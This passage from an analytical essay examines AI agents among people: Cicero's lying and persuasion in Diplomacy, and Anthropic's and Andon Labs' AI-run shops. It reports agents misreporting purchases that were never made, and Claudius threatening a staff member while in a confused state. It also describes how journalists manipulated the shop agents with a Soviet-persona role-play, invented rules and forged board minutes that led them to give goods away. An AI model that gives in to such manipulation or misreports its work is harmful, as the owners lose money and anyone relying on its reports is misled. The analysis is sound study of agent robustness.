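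To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before talks began, and took the equivalent plans from Cicero's records. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient had not planned the suggested move but then made it. A second program searched the messages for promised moves that the sender did not make.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Suggestions that succeeded |
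|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than people did, yet players marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. That looks like a behaviour error, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only about half of the broken promises flagged by the detection program were real, and that program could not detect a player who agreed to an alliance and then betrayed it. People were also poor at spotting each other's lies, catching only five of the 45 that players admitted to telling.

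People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted 273 deliberate lies to Cicero, about 5 per cent of the messages people sent it, and 45 to other people, about 2 per cent. Their explanation is that people believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, the lying resembles the exploitation of cooperative machines in the experiments with pairs. But Cicero was often the strongest player, and people may have had more reason to mislead whoever was winning.

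People took up Cicero's suggestions about half as often as each other's, and Cicero took up theirs even less. People may have distrusted a bot, or Cicero's suggestions may have served its own plans and offered them little. The study can't separate these explanations. Comparing the games with the 2022 league doesn't show what effect disclosure had either, because the later games also had more bots and a limit of ten minutes a turn.

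Cicero's language model was also far weaker than those of 2026, so its lack of persuasiveness may not apply to newer systems. Game results would still be an incomplete measure of those systems, because a program can win most of its games in a group while its partners distrust it and rarely act on its proposals.

### Project Vend, 2025

Diplomacy players expect some deception. An AI shopkeeper at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had customers who were testing it, and it often treated them as people it should help.

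Anthropic set up the shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Anthropic's chat system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and played the wholesaler, which the set-up did not make clear to Claudius. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Willison quotes Claudius's instructions, which were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero.

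Claudius and a customer had to agree on what to sell and at what price. Claudius's goal was profit. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees, and many wanted a bargain or wanted to see what they could make Claudius do. They talked it into offering many discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too. Claudius bought many and sold them at a loss.

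Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. On that view, Claudius made a goal error by treating a tester or bargain hunter as a customer with a fair claim. But it may also have understood what these people wanted and given in anyway. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount in a shop where 99 per cent of customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The kitchen agents that correctly identified a partner's task but then failed to act on it had a similar problem.

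Some of the AI's mistakes had nothing to do with motives. It asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of drinks priced at $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For two days it was also wrong about who was in the group. It described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this.

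### An AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now keep customer records and see what it had paid for each item. It also had a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided requests to treat customers leniently.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash refused over a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It and Claudius also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. One likely reason Cash didn't help more is that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had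 many of the same weaknesses and would have caught few of the errors they led to.

Fixed procedures seem to have helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates became longer and more realistic. The procedure worked whether or not the customer was honest, so Claudius did not need to judge anyone's motives. A new agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise also did well, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

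By the end of this phase, weeks with a loss had become rare. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed. Many customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so part of the improvement may have come from them and not the AI.

Claudius was still easy to mislead about what the group wanted. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

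### The newspaper's shop

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists test a similar shop for three weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the first version, which also ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people were using it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the AI that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another told it that it had to stop charging to comply with an invented company rule, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

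After a week, Anthropic replaced it with a version that ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its manager. For a while, this version refused to cut prices. A journalist then produced forged documents, including the minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news to Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

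In the shop, the false belief was about who had the authority to set its goal. A better estimate of how many customers were dishonest would have helped only a little, because a shopkeeper has to obey its real owners even if most of the people who write to it are trying to deceive it. It needs a settled rule about whose instructions prevail, which the crews at Überlingen also lacked. The owners of a shop also need a channel that customers cannot write to. Without one, even a member who waits for assurance, as in Sugden's theory, can be deceived by forged minutes.

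The companies offered another explanation, that Claudius had accumulated so many messages and instructions that it lost track of its goals. They also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions their customers use. Either could be true, and a single run with no comparison cannot show which. Anthropic had also invited the journalists to try to break the shop, so their success shows that determined people could do it, but not how often ordinary customers would try. The journalists do not seem to have misjudged the AI. They worked out what would persuade it and took advantage, so more accurate beliefs on their part would not have saved the shop.

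*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo turned down requests for firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as official, and Vendo rejected that too. This may be progress, but it is unclear whether Vendo recognised the forgery. If Vendo would have refused the request anyway, the refusal is weak evidence that it disbelieved the letter.

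Andon Labs had by then also put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, and the agents hired human staff for both. These would be better examples of mixed groups, because people and agents work together there every day. But so far the evidence on how well they work comes largely from the company's co-founder, who said the agents do best when the business is simple.

Vendo had trouble with a fairly simple task once dozens of requests arrived together. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. Anyone relying on those records would have made a behaviour error about Vendo, however well they understood its goals. Vendo ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.
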